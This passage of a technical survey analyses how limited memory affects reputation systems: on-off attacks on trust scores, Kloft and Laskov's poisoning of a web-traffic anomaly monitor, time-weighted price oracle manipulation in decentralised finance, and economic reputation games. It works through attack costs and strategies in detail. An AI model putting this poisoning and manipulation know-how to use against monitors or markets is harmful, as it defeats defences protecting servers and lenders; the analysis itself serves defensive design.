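*TrustGuard* reduces the storage a long history needs by recording older intervals in less detail. It stores one number for the latest interval, one for the two before that, one for the four before those, and so on, so that eight numbers cover about 256 intervals. When an attacker followed a cycle of 100 intervals, a plain history of 10 intervals let it recover from a long bad spell within 10 intervals. The compressed history prevented this, though an attacker could still erase its past by waiting out all 256 intervals. Designers sometimes choose a short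 memory only to save space, but this method saves most of the space while keeping a summary of the older evidence.

### A window that counts ratings instead of seconds

Some sliding windows cover a fixed period of time, so an attacker can also escape its record by misbehaving and then doing nothing until the bad ratings expire. A window that covers a minimum number of ratings removes this option.

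*An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* tests a window of recent ratings. Each device rates the services it receives by how promptly they arrive. It drops its oldest ratings only when it holds more than 20 and at least 5 would remain. It multiplies the average of the ratings it keeps by a penalty based on how many of them are bad, and a central server combines the devices' scores.

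The researchers simulated 50 devices and one on–off attacker in 12 scripted cases, and compared their scheme with two others that weight recent ratings more heavily. Their scheme gave the attacker a score that was on average about 42% lower than under one of the other schemes and 44% lower than under the second. When devices requested a service only every 150 or 300 seconds, which left the other schemes' windows nearly empty, the reductions were 23% to 32%.

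The timing of the attacks explains part of the difference in the other ten cases. The server recalculated scores every 100 seconds, and each attack cycle also lasted 100 seconds, so an attacker that began each cycle badly and ended it well was always assessed just after a good spell. This helped it against a score that favours recent conduct. When the attacker spent 50 seconds on each kind of conduct, its score was 55% lower than under the first rival if the cycle ended well, but only 28% lower if it ended badly. A real attacker that knew the schedule would end each cycle well, so the 55% figure may be more relevant.

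A low score for an attacker is useful only if honest providers score much higher. In a test with three providers and some dishonest raters, the honest provider scored about 0.9, while one that behaved well half the time scored between 0.2 and 0.3. However, the scheme was slower to recognise good conduct. In another test, where 10% of devices gave honest providers unfairly low ratings, its error was almost 60% higher than one rival's.

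The penalty also has an odd shape. With the settings in the experiment, it multiplies the score by

1/(number of bad ratings + 1)^0.25

The first bad rating cuts the score by 16%, but the tenth cuts it by only about 2%. An attacker that already has one bad rating therefore has less reason to avoid another, which favours grouping bad acts together.

### Attackers that change their plans

The simulated attackers in these experiments follow a script even when the defence has made it unprofitable. The results therefore show how a score responds to one pattern of conduct, but not how much an attacker would gain by looking for a better one.

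Srivatsa and colleagues partly recognise the problem. They tried four patterns of bad conduct and found that regular switching cost the attacker least. Switching at random times cost 2.28 times as much, moving between random levels of good conduct 2.08 times as much, and changing smoothly 1.36 times as much. They also argue that an attacker who knew the length of the stored history would set its switching period to that length. But an attacker could use many other patterns, and could base each decision on its current score. It could also save its bad acts for the most valuable transactions, which an average of good and bad acts wouldn't reveal.

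The settings can also fit the simulated behaviour too closely. For the 2025 scheme, the researchers tried different strengths for the rewards and penalties and kept those that gave the most accurate scores in the simulated scenarios. These settings may do worse against an attacker with a different schedule.

Proofs like Salehi-Abari and White's cover every setting of a model, but only for the attack they describe. Suppose a con-man facing AER can freely discard its identity and return as a newcomer. With the gains used above, a newcomer on Yu and Singh's scale needs 18 good acts to reach the threshold. It can then cheat, perform about 11 more good acts, cheat again and start over under a new name. It needs about 29 good acts for every two bad ones, however often it repeats the cycle. Making new identities harder to obtain would help more here than making the penalties steeper.

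Because the score follows a fixed rule, a designer could look for the attacker's best plan. For each possible score, a computer can compare the profit from cheating now with the profit from preserving the score for later, taking into account that the attacker can also leave. Testing a defence against that plan would be much more informative than testing it against a preset schedule of good and bad conduct, although the result would still depend on the designer's assumptions about the attacker's options and patience.

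### Reports that arrive late

Even a score with the right weights can be out of date because reports take time to arrive. In a *reputation lag attack*, the agent cheats many victims before news from the first one spreads. Using a formal model of the attack, Sean Sirur and Tim Muller show that if reputation does not decay, the most damaging attacker first behaves well, then waits, and then cheats. They also show that users always benefit from communicating more with each other.

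Delayed reports make forgetting much less effective against a single burst of bad acts. If every report in the earlier example arrives 20 acts late, the agent can commit 25 bad acts under exponential decay before service stops, instead of 5. Under equal weighting, the number rises from 251 to 271. Forgetting still helps a great deal, but shortening the memory further can't bring the burst below 20 acts.

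*TrustGuard* has a similar weakness, because the trusted server it relies on to settle disputes is sometimes offline. When the offline periods were 5% as long as the stored history, the attackers' cost fell by 10%, and at 30% it fell by 34%. The drop depends on how long the offline periods are relative to the history, so Srivatsa and colleagues recommend a long history partly because it lets the server stay offline longer without lowering the attackers' cost any further.

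## A network monitor fed planted data

Kloft and Laskov studied the poisoning of a monitor that guards a web server by flagging requests too unlike past ones. The monitor converts each request into a list of numbers, such as how often each sequence of three bytes occurs, and treats the list as a point in space. The average of past points is the *centre*. The monitor accepts a new request if its point lies within a fixed distance of the centre, called the *radius*, and flags it otherwise.

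Normal traffic changes, so the monitor keeps learning. Each accepted request x moves the centre c by the usual update, c ← c + α(x − c), and rejected requests have no effect. The radius stays fixed, because a radius that adapted would give attackers a second thing to manipulate.

The attacker has an *exploit*, a request that makes a vulnerable server run harmful code, but the monitor currently rejects it. The attacker therefore plants harmless requests that move the centre towards the exploit. If the exploit is 1.18 radii from the centre, the centre has to move 0.18 radii for the monitor to accept the exploit.

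### The best place to plant a request

An accepted request moves the centre by α times its distance from the centre, and the monitor ignores any request beyond the radius. The best planted request is therefore exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit, where it moves the centre by α times the radius. The edge moves too, so the next planted request can be slightly further out.

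Let D be the total shift in radii after i planted requests, and suppose for now that the attacker sends all the new traffic. Under equal weighting, with n clean requests already in the record, the gains are 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2) and so on. Their sum is no more than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i, so

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

An attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) planted requests to cause a shift of D, so the number required grows exponentially with the distance. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis of this attack to work by Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph in 2005 and 2006. Their result was encouraging for defenders, because the attacker's requests lengthen the record and make later requests less effective.

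Kloft and Laskov then asked what happens if the monitor forgets. With exponential decay and a gain fixed at 1/n, every planted request moves the centre by the same 1/n of a radius, so

D = i/n

The number of planted requests now grows only in proportion to the distance:

| Shift needed | Equal weighting, 1,000 clean requests | Equal weighting, 100,000 clean requests | Exponential decay, α = 1/1,000 |
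| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 19,700 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 172,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 1.9 million | 3,000 |

The exponential growth matters only for distant exploits. At 0.18 radii, equal weighting hardly helps a new monitor but helps a great deal once the record is long.

The proof of the i/n result covers exponential decay. Kloft and Laskov also prove that it holds on average if the monitor discards a random old request each time it adds a new one, and they treat a strict sliding window as essentially equivalent. This equivalence is reasonable if the window has the same noise as the exponential average, which for a gain of 1/1,000 means a window of about 2,000 requests. The attacker then needs about 3,300 planted requests for a shift of three radii. With a window of 1,000, the attacker needs only about 1,670.

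They also tested a rule that discards the old request most similar to the new one. This should preserve the variety in the record, since planted requests would mostly replace each other. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of planted points. The attack was slow when each point had only a few numbers, but with 100 numbers per point it was faster than against exponential decay.

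### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

Real servers also receive honest requests, which pull the centre back. Suppose that a share ν of new requests is planted, and that the honest ones average out to the original centre. A planted request moves the centre α radii towards the exploit. An honest request moves it back by αD on average, because D is the distance between the centre and the honest average. The expected change per request is therefore

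α × [ν − (1 − ν)D]

This is positive while D is below ν/(1 − ν) and zero when D reaches it, so the expected shift can approach ν/(1 − ν) but never exceed it. On average, an attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, one who sends 20% by at most 0.25 radii, and one who sends half by at most one radius.

The gain only multiplies the bracket, so the memory length affects how fast the centre moves but not where it stops. Kloft and Laskov prove the ceiling for exponential decay and call it a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for a monitor that never forgets. But the ceiling assumes that the attacker controls only part of the traffic, while the exponential bound holds even when the attacker controls all of it.

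With the same share of traffic, equal weighting has the same ceiling. The expected change has the same bracket, with a gain of 1/(n + i) instead of 1/n. After i new requests, honest and planted together, the remaining distance to the ceiling, as a fraction of the whole, is about

- e^(−(1 − ν)i/n) under exponential decay
- (1 + i/n)^(−(1 − ν)) under equal weighting

Both fall to zero, but the fraction for equal weighting falls far more slowly. For an attacker with 20% of the traffic, the number of new requests before the centre has covered half or nine tenths of the distance is:

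| Part of the ceiling reached | Exponential decay, α = 1/1,000 | Equal weighting, 1,000 clean requests | Equal weighting, 100,000 clean requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 870 | 1,380 | 138,000 |
| Nine tenths | 2,880 | 16,800 | 1.7 million |

So forgetting gives a defender no lower ceiling in exchange for the faster attack. The reason to forget is still that honest traffic drifts.

A short memory has another drawback, which the expected shift doesn't capture. Each request has more weight, so the centre varies more around its expected position. If honest requests have a standard deviation of 0.3 radii along the direction of the exploit, the centre's standard deviation is about 0.007 radii with a gain of 1/1,000 but 0.03 with a gain of 1/50. An attacker who can track the centre and is just short of the goal could wait until the centre happens to move close enough, then send the exploit.

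### When the monitor starts rejecting honest requests

The ceiling assumes that the monitor accepts every honest request however far the centre has moved, which Kloft and Laskov call somewhat unrealistic. In practice, as the accepted region moves towards the exploit, some honest requests on the opposite side fall outside it. The monitor rejects these, so they no longer pull the centre back. If all honest requests originally lay within one radius of the centre, none would remain inside the region after a shift of two radii, and the attacker would control everything the monitor learns from.

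Those rejections are also a warning sign. Kloft and Laskov add a rule that if the monitor rejects more than a fraction f of honest requests, it returns to a safe earlier state. Assuming that honest traffic is spread symmetrically along the attack direction, they prove that the expected shift stays below

[ν + f(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − f)]

With 5% of the traffic planted and f = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 under the simpler assumption. A strict limit on false alarms therefore keeps nearly all of the protection.

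The rule relies on a saved copy of the old centre, a memory that does not fade. If honest traffic has changed since the monitor saved the copy, going back to it will cause more false alarms. The limit must also allow ordinary variation, or the monitor would hardly ever learn.

### Recovery after the attack

Forgetting has a clear advantage once the planted requests stop, because the centre then has to adjust as it would after a sudden jump in honest traffic. With a gain of 1/1,000, about 690 honest requests halve the shift. Under equal weighting, halving it takes as many honest requests as there are requests in the record when the attack ends, counting all those that arrived during the attack.

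Take an exploit that needs a shift of 0.18 radii and an attacker who sends 20% of the traffic for 10,000 requests. For simplicity, assume again that the monitor accepts all honest requests:

| | Exponential decay, α = 1/1,000 | Equal weighting, 1,000 clean requests | Equal weighting, 100,000 clean requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests before the exploit gets through | 1,590 | 3,910 | 391,000 |
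| Honest requests after the attack before the monitor blocks it again | 330 | 2,030 | None, as the attack fails |

The monitor with the long record is the safest here, but a patient attacker could still get through after 391,000 requests. Removing even half of the shift would then take almost half a million honest requests.

The value of quick recovery depends on what the attacker wants. An exploit may need to get through only once to take over a server, so delaying it matters more than recovering afterwards. Recovery matters more when each wrong decision causes a separate loss, as when a biased rating misleads one customer after another. Slow recovery under equal weighting is also less of a problem if an operator discovers the attack, because the operator can reset the centre by hand.

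### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests to a German research institute over ten days and drew a sample of 2,950 for their experiments. For the attacks, they used 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit that security professionals use to test defences.

An attacker can't pick any point in space, because it has to send a request that a server will process without an error. The researchers therefore built each planted request by joining pieces of normal ones, and suggested placing these pieces in a part of the request that the server ignores. These compromises made the attack roughly half as fast as the i/n formula predicts.

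In the test where the attacker sent all the new traffic, the monitor stored 250 requests and discarded the one most similar to each new arrival. The attack was still fast, since the attacker had to plant only about 5 to 88 requests, depending on the exploit, or 2% to 35% of the number stored. Kloft and Laskov chose this version of the monitor because the other ways of discarding data were easy to attack.

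They next asked what share of traffic an attacker would need. With 1,000 training requests, the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. Putting these distances into the ceiling formula gives required shares of 5.5% to 15.2%. Simulated attacks on a monitor with exponential decay agreed closely with the formula:

| Exploit | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
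| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closest to normal traffic | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Furthest from normal traffic | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

They conclude that producing this much traffic could be impractical on a very busy site. The site they recorded was much quieter, with about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker there would need to plant about 840 requests a day for the easiest exploit and 2,600 for the hardest. A single computer could easily send even the larger number, which is one request every 33 seconds. The ceiling is therefore a strong defence only if honest traffic is heavy or the operator limits how much any one source can contribute.

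The experiments support the formula for the ceiling better than they support any particular memory length. The simulated attacks on real traffic used only one memory length, so they did not test whether the ceiling stays the same for others. The honest requests came from a fixed sample in random order, so the traffic never drifted and the experiments could not measure the benefit of forgetting.

### Price averages that one trade can move

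Unlike the network monitor, some price averages put no limit on how far away a planted observation can be. *Decentralised finance* consists of lending and trading services that run as programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger to which computers add a block of transactions every few seconds. A lending program has to value a borrower's collateral, and may do so with a *time-weighted average price*, which averages the collateral's price over a sliding window of the last M blocks.

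A borrower who can inflate the average can borrow more than the collateral is worth and never repay. In April 2022, an attacker took about $15.6 million from the lending service Inverse Finance by inflating such an average.

If the price is normal in every block but one, then to lift the average by a fraction L the attacker has to multiply the price in that block by

1 + M × L

To lift a 30-block average by 50% in a single block, an attacker must raise the price 16-fold. ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022), which builds on an analysis by Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, gives the example of an attacker who doubles a 100-block average by raising the price 101-fold in a single block.

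What such a rise costs depends on how the market works. Many blockchain markets are pools that hold x tokens and y dollars, set the price at y/x, and keep the product xy constant when people trade. To raise the price r-fold, the attacker has to increase the dollars in the pool to y√r, which reduces the tokens to x/√r. It pays y(√r − 1) and receives tokens worth y(1 − 1/√r) at the normal price. Its loss is therefore

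y × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

as Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, set out. They also show that the cost of each further increase in price rises until the price has tripled and falls after that. Very large spikes are therefore cheaper than one might expect.

The alternative to a spike is to hold the price 50% too high throughout the window. Other traders sell into the inflated price and push it back down, so suppose that the attacker has to pay the loss again in every block. As multiples of the dollars in the pool, the two plans cost:

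| Blocks in the average | Price rise needed in one block | Cost of the one-block spike | Cost of a 50% rise in every block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6-fold | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 16-fold | 2.25 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 51-fold | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| 300 | 151-fold | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 501-fold | 20.4 | 41.2 |

A longer memory makes both plans more expensive, as it did for the network monitor. But beyond about 194 blocks the spike is the cheaper plan, and its cost grows only with the square root of the window's length. Making the window ten times longer then raises the cost of the attack only about threefold, while the price the lender uses becomes much more out of date.

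### Attackers who control consecutive blocks

The calculation above assumes that other traders can take advantage of the inflated price before the attacker reverses its trade. This has not been guaranteed since September 2022, when the Ethereum blockchain began choosing in advance who would add each block, from among *validators* who have deposited money as a stake. A validator due to add two blocks in a row can inflate the price at the end of the first and reverse the trade at the start of the second, before anyone else can act, so it loses only the trading fees.

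ChainSecurity calculated that a validator with 0.15% of the total stake, worth about $35 million at the time, would get two blocks in a row every 62 days on average. The attacker still needs enough money for the first trade. The 16-fold rise takes three times the dollars in the pool, though most of that money comes back 12 seconds later. A longer window increases the sum the attacker needs for those 12 seconds much more than it increases the loss.

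Changing how the program averages prices can help more than changing the window. In *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake*, Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022) studied the exchange Uniswap, whose newer version uses a geometric average. This multiplies M prices together and takes the Mth root, which greatly reduces the effect of a single extreme price. To raise a 30-block geometric average by 50% in one block, a manipulator must multiply the price by 1.5^30, or about 190,000, compared with 16 for an arithmetic average.

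One analysis found that to lift a 30-minute average, which covers 150 blocks, by 20%, an attacker would have to raise the price more than 700 billion-fold in one block. In one large pool this would have required about $710 billion. Keeping the price high for two blocks would have cut that to $978 million, so the protection weakens quickly against a validator who controls several blocks.

They therefore suggest limiting how much each new price can differ from the one before, for example to a factor of about 2.5. This limit works somewhat like the network monitor's radius. The attacker would have to inflate at least 30 of the 150 blocks to achieve the 20% lift, and they estimate it would need about 40% of Ethereum's total stake to expect enough opportunities. Genuine price changes of more than 2.5-fold between blocks would take longer to register, but such changes are rare for most assets.

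Another option is to use the median price in the window. An attacker would then have to inflate the price in more than half the blocks, no matter how large the rise in each. Doubling the window doubles the number of blocks the attacker has to control, but the lender also takes about twice as long to notice a genuine fall in price.

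## Buyers who see only a seller's recent record

Trust scores and network monitors follow fixed rules, but a buyer can also reason about a seller's motives. Economists study this in *reputation games*, in which one seller meets a long series of buyers who each buy once. Seeing less of the seller's past helps buyers in some of these models and hurts them in others.

One example can explain most of the results. It comes from Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, and concerns a seller of customised goods, such as printed shirts. For each order, the seller either customises the goods properly or cheats by sending standard ones. The buyer decides, without knowing which she will get, whether to keep the whole order or return part of it. Customising costs the seller c more than cheating. If the buyer returns part of the order, the gap widens to c + v, because goods made for one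 customer are hard to resell. A third number, x, sets how much confidence the buyer needs. With c = 0.2, v = 0.3 and x = 0.8, the payoffs are:

| | Buyer keeps the whole order | Buyer returns part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller customises | Seller 0.8, buyer 1 | Seller −0.2, buyer 0.8 |
| Seller cheats | Seller 1, buyer −0.8 | Seller 0.3, buyer 0 |

If the buyer thinks the seller will customise with probability p, keeping the order gives her p − 0.8(1 − p) on average and returning part gives her 0.8p. Keeping it is better when p is at least 0.8, so she tolerates up to a 20% risk of being cheated.

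Whatever the buyer does, the seller earns more from a single sale by cheating. The buyer expects this and returns part of the order, so the seller gets 0.3 and the buyer gets nothing. If the seller could bind itself to customising every order, buyers would keep their orders and the seller would earn 0.8 per sale, which economists call its *commitment payoff*.

### What a full record gives the seller

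In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed how a reputation can replace a binding promise. Suppose buyers see every past order and believe there is a small chance that the seller is *committed*, meaning that it always customises. Otherwise, the seller is *strategic* and does whatever earns it the most over time. A strategic seller can imitate a committed one.

A buyer who returns part of her order must have thought the probability of customised goods was below 0.8. If the seller customises anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that it is committed by more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. That probability can't exceed 1, so if it starts at 1%, a seller that always customises will meet at most 20 buyers who return goods, however long it trades. The loss from those returns matters little to a patient seller, which can therefore secure almost 0.8 per order in every *equilibrium*, meaning every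 set of plans in which nobody gains by changing only their own.

This is a guarantee for the seller, and buyers can do much worse. Pei cites an earlier result with Li that, when buyers see the whole record, the seller may customise as rarely as

x(1 − c − v)/(1 − xc − v)

of the time, which is 74% with the payoffs above. In the worst such equilibrium, buyers average about 0.59 instead of 1. (Pei gives their lowest possible payoff as zero, but a buyer gets at least 0.8 whenever the seller customises, so zero is too low for this version of the game.)

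Reputations are also less durable when buyers see only noisy evidence, such as reviews. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that in a broad class of such games, buyers with a full record eventually learn that a strategic seller isn't committed. Suppose a customised order gets a good review 90% of the time and a standard one 60% of the time. If buyers expect a strategic seller to cheat, each bad review cuts the odds that the seller is committed to a quarter of what they were. A bad review lowers odds of 1,000 to 1 to 250 to 1, and the next buyer still keeps her order. The seller can therefore cheat without immediate punishment, but its reviews will be worse on average than a committed seller's. After it has cheated on about 18 orders, the odds typically fall to 4 to 1, below which buyers start returning goods.

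*Learning under Bounded Memory* (Monte, 2009) shows that in a particular class of games, this result depends on unlimited memory. If the evidence is noisy enough, a player with bounded memory may never learn anything. Forgetting can therefore preserve a seller's reputation indefinitely, though whether buyers benefit depends on how the seller behaves.

### Why the seller never spends a reputation in order to rebuild it

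In Pei's model, each buyer sees only how many of the last K orders the seller customised, not which ones. Once the seller has filled K orders, the buyer also doesn't know how long it has been trading. Pei proves that a strategic seller's best plan is never an on–off attack, in which it cheats each time its record is clean again.

Whether a seller's record is clean or its only lapse is about to drop out of the window, its record after the next order will be clean if it customises that order and will contain exactly one lapse if it cheats. The choice has the same future consequences in both situations, so a seller that cheats in one and customises in the other must do so because of the current sale.

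Customising costs 0.2 when the buyer keeps the order and 0.5 when she returns part of it. A seller that cheats with a clean record and customises when a lapse is about to expire must therefore face buyers who trust the record with a lapse at least as much as the clean one. But buyers see only the number of lapses, so they would trust every record with one lapse that much. The seller would then do better to cheat again each time the old lapse expired than to clean its record, which contradicts the plan to rebuild. Pei's full proof also covers plans with several lapses.

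A strategic seller may still cheat from a clean record once and never restore it. A buyer who sees a clean record, and has no idea how old the business is, therefore considers it unlikely that she has arrived at that one moment. If π is the initial probability that the seller is committed and δ is the probability that it stays in business after each order, her estimate of the risk is at most

(1 − δ)(1 − π)/π

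With π = 0.01 and δ = 0.999, this is 9.9%, below the 20% she tolerates. A seller that always customises can therefore count on every buyer after the first K. With K = 4, it earns at least 0.796 per order on average. A patient seller can earn nearly its full commitment payoff even if each buyer sees only the previous order.

### Why longer windows can leave cheating unpunished

The seller's guarantee doesn't depend on K, but the buyers' guarantee does. Suppose buyers expect a strategic seller to cheat on one order in every K. After the first few orders, each buyer sees that the seller has cheated once and knows that the seller is strategic. She doesn't know when it happened, so she puts the chance that the seller will cheat on her order at about 1/K.

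With K = 5, that chance is 20% and the buyer is just willing to keep the whole order. The seller goes unpunished and averages 0.84, more than the 0.80 it would earn by always customising, so it cheats as expected, and buyers average only 0.64. With K = 4, the chance is 25% and every buyer returns part of her order. If the seller cheated as expected, it would average −0.075, so it prefers to customise every time, and buyers can't go on expecting it to cheat.

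Pei's exact cutoff is 1/(1 − x), rounded up if it isn't a whole number. With x = 0.8 the cutoff is 5, as in the example. Buyers are sure of nearly their best payoff only if K is below the cutoff, so the window here can cover at most four orders. The window can be longer if buyers are more cautious. If they needed only 50% confidence, the cutoff would be 2 and the guarantee would hold only for K = 1. At 95% confidence the cutoff would be 20.

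The seller could cheat irregularly, so ruling out one regular pattern doesn't prove the guarantee. Pei groups records by how many lapses they contain and studies how often the seller moves between groups. Because the seller never lapses from a clean record and then restores it, moves between a clean record and a record with one lapse must be rare. The seller therefore can't stay at one lapse for long unless it keeps replacing the old lapse with a new one, which buyers would punish below the cutoff. Records with one lapse must then be rare too, and the same reasoning extends to two lapses, three and so on.

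Above the cutoff, the amount of cheating that buyers may have to accept doesn't rise steadily. If they see K orders, there is an equilibrium in which the seller gets away with the largest whole number of lapses that is no more than 20% of K:

| Orders each buyer sees | Unpunished lapses per window | Share of orders | Buyers' average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.64 |
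| 9 | 1 | 11% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 14 | 2 | 14% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.64 |

A patient agent that keeps its trust score near a threshold of 0.8 could also misbehave on about one act in five. Short windows do better because lapses come in whole numbers, and even one lapse in a window of four orders is more than buyers will tolerate.

This makes the guarantee sensitive to accidents. If a well-meaning seller makes a mistake on one order in 20, about 19% of its four-order records will contain a mistake. Pei shows that the results still hold when buyers' observations contain errors, but only if those errors are rare enough. Reviews on real websites may well contain more errors than that.

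### When buyers know which acts came last

Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about rebuilding. In their model, buyers also see only the seller's last few acts, but in order. A strategic seller cheats, regains trust step by step, and then cheats again.

Buyers in the middle of this cycle know the seller is strategic, because an old lapse is still on its record. They still trust it, because they expect it to behave well while it rebuilds its reputation. Liu and Skrzypacz call the result a "reputation bubble". These buyers benefit as trust rises, but the loss falls on a later buyer who sees a clean record and can't tell a committed seller from a strategic one about to cheat.

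The sequence of lapses and good orders matters because it lets buyers treat a recent lapse more harshly than an old one. With K = 2, buyers could trust a seller that cheated two orders ago more than one with a clean record, because they expect the first to finish rebuilding its record and fear that the second will cheat. The first seller has a reason to finish, since buyers would distrust it again if it cheated. If buyers saw only the number of lapses, they would have to trust a seller equally whether its one lapse was recent or old, and this reason would disappear.

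Pei tested this assumption by letting buyers in the customised-goods game see the exact order. If the window is long enough, some equilibria then leave both the seller and the buyers clearly worse off than if the seller always customised. But if each buyer has only a small chance of seeing the order, the original results still hold.

The models also differ on when cheating is most tempting. In Pei's game, good conduct costs the seller less when the buyer trusts it, because the buyer doesn't send back goods that nobody else wants. Liu and Skrzypacz assume that trust makes cheating more profitable, as when trusting buyers buy more and the seller saves more by cutting corners. Such a seller has reason to behave well while trust is low and cheat once it is high. When Pei gave the seller this kind of payoff, while still hiding the order of the seller's past actions from buyers, it could again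 be worthwhile for the seller to lose its reputation by cheating and then rebuild it. In some equilibria the seller could no longer count on its commitment payoff.

What buyers know about each other also matters. Pei cites an earlier model of his in which buyers see a limited number of the seller's past actions and everything that happened in the latest sale, including what the previous buyer did. Buyers may then copy the previous buyer's distrust even when the seller has behaved well. In some equilibria the seller gains nothing from its reputation. A marketplace that shows recent sales alongside recent ratings could therefore weaken the incentive the ratings are supposed to create.

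### Coarse ratings and buyers who read averages

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that reputations fade when buyers see a seller's entire noisy record. In 2011, Mehmet Ekmekci proposed that a platform could see every signal about a seller but publish only one of a limited number of ratings. Ekmekci showed that a suitable rating system has an equilibrium in which the seller can expect nearly its commitment payoff after every possible history. Buyers never learn enough to become certain about the seller, so the seller always has something to gain from good conduct.

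This differs from a sliding window because the platform keeps old evidence and can use it when deciding whether to change a rating. Ekmekci also found that hiding information helps only if buyers believe the seller might be committed; otherwise, no rating system can improve on the payoffs possible with full information. He also constructed rating systems that raise the payoffs of almost all buyers while lowering the seller's, so the best system depends on whom the platform wants to help.

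In a 2012 model by Philippe Jehiel and Larry Samuelson, buyers know how often each type of seller behaves well on average. They treat that average as a fixed probability and don't realise that a strategic seller changes its conduct as its reputation changes. The strategic seller first builds up its reputation or runs it down, depending on where it starts, and then keeps manipulating it to stay around the level at which buyers still trust it. It can earn more than its commitment payoff this way.

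The buyers in Pei's model also see only counts, but they understand that a seller with a clean record may plan to behave differently from one that has already cheated. Hiding the order of events therefore protects buyers only if they reason correctly about the counts they see. Naive buyers who see only an average may be easy to exploit.

### When a seller's efforts to look good harm buyers

A seller can also harm buyers by trying to look honest. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki described this problem in 2003 using the example of a mechanic who knows whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. Motorists see which repairs the mechanic did in the past but not which ones the cars needed. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, but avoids replacing engines even when necessary because motorists might take a replacement as a sign of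 dishonesty. Motorists foresee this and stop hiring either kind.

In *Bad Reputation under Bounded and Fading Memory*, Sperisen (2018) finds no length of sliding window at which the record is useful and does no harm. If the window is long, a suspicious repair keeps motorists away, and their absence shows up on the record and discourages the next motorists, an effect he calls an "echo". If the window is short, the honest mechanic no longer worries about appearances, but only because motorists learn too little for the record to affect their decisions.

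He gets a qualitatively different result when memory fades gradually, with motorists sampling past jobs at random and being less likely to see older ones. Windows and gradual decay perform similarly when they track drift that isn't strategic, but they may not when a seller responds to being watched.

### What an average over the last M sales rewards

Many marketplaces show buyers a simple average of a seller's recent ratings. In 2010, Christina Aperjis and Ramesh Johari studied when a seller would describe its goods truthfully under this display, taking as given how much buyers will pay at each average rating. They found that averaging over a longer window tends to make patient sellers more honest but sellers with higher-quality goods less honest. They found the same for averages that weight recent ratings more heavily.

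This simplified example, which isn't from the paper, shows how both effects can arise. For each sale, a seller has either a good item or a poor one. It earns nothing if it describes a poor item honestly, but it can lie and charge the price of a good one, and then receives one bad rating. Suppose the price is proportional to the fifth power of the seller's average rating, on a scale from zero to one. A seller rated 0.8 then gets about a third of the price that a seller with a perfect rating gets.

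With a window of five sales, one lie lowers a perfect rating to 0.8 and takes about 67% off the price of the next five good items. With a window of 20, it lowers the rating to 0.95 and takes about 23% off the price of the next 20. If every item were good, the seller would lose more in total with the longer window, about 4.5 full prices compared with 3.4, but the loss would be spread further into the future.

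A seller that cares almost as much about later sales as about the next one pays attention to the total, so the longer window deters it more. An impatient seller pays attention mainly to the next few sales, where the shorter window hurts more. Compare a patient seller that has a good item only one time in four and values each sale at 99% of the one before with an impatient seller that has a good item nine times in ten and values each sale at 70% of the one before. The table gives the future loss from one lie as a multiple of the immediate gain, so that a lie pays when the number is below 1:

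| | Window of 5 | Window of 20 | Exponential decay, α = 0.33 | Exponential decay, α = 0.095 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient seller, mostly poor goods | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Impatient seller, mostly good ones | 1.17 | 0.47 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

The gains match the noise of the two windows and lead to the same decisions. A longer memory makes the patient seller honest and the impatient seller dishonest.

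High quality gives a seller a reason to be honest, because a seller with more good items has more future sales to protect. When the window is short, this makes up for the seller's impatience. Lengthening the window delays the punishment for lying, and the sellers who stop being honest are the impatient ones whose high quality had kept them honest.

The example also depends on how steeply the price rises near a perfect rating. If the price were proportional to the rating, one bad rating would cost a seller the same total under every window. A longer window would only postpone the loss, so it would make no seller more honest. To choose M, a platform therefore needs to know how buyers react to the first few bad ratings and how patient its sellers are.

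### Why the models disagree

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the results are of different kinds. Pei shows that with short windows, every equilibrium is good for buyers. With longer windows, the seller always customises in some equilibria, but others are bad for buyers, and the theory doesn't predict which will occur. Ekmekci shows only that a good equilibrium exists under his rating system. A cautious designer would prefer a guarantee that every equilibrium is good, but one who can influence what buyers and sellers expect might accept a system with at least one good equilibrium.

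The two models' results also differ because their buyers respond differently to a seller's record. In Aperjis and Johari's model, buyers pay prices set by a fixed schedule based on the record, so a longer window changes only the size and timing of the penalty for a lapse. In Pei's model, a longer window also makes buyers less willing to punish a lapse, because one lapse among many orders is weak evidence about the next order. A platform could avoid relying on buyers' willingness to punish by penalising sellers itself, for example by hiding their listings for a fixed time after a lapse.

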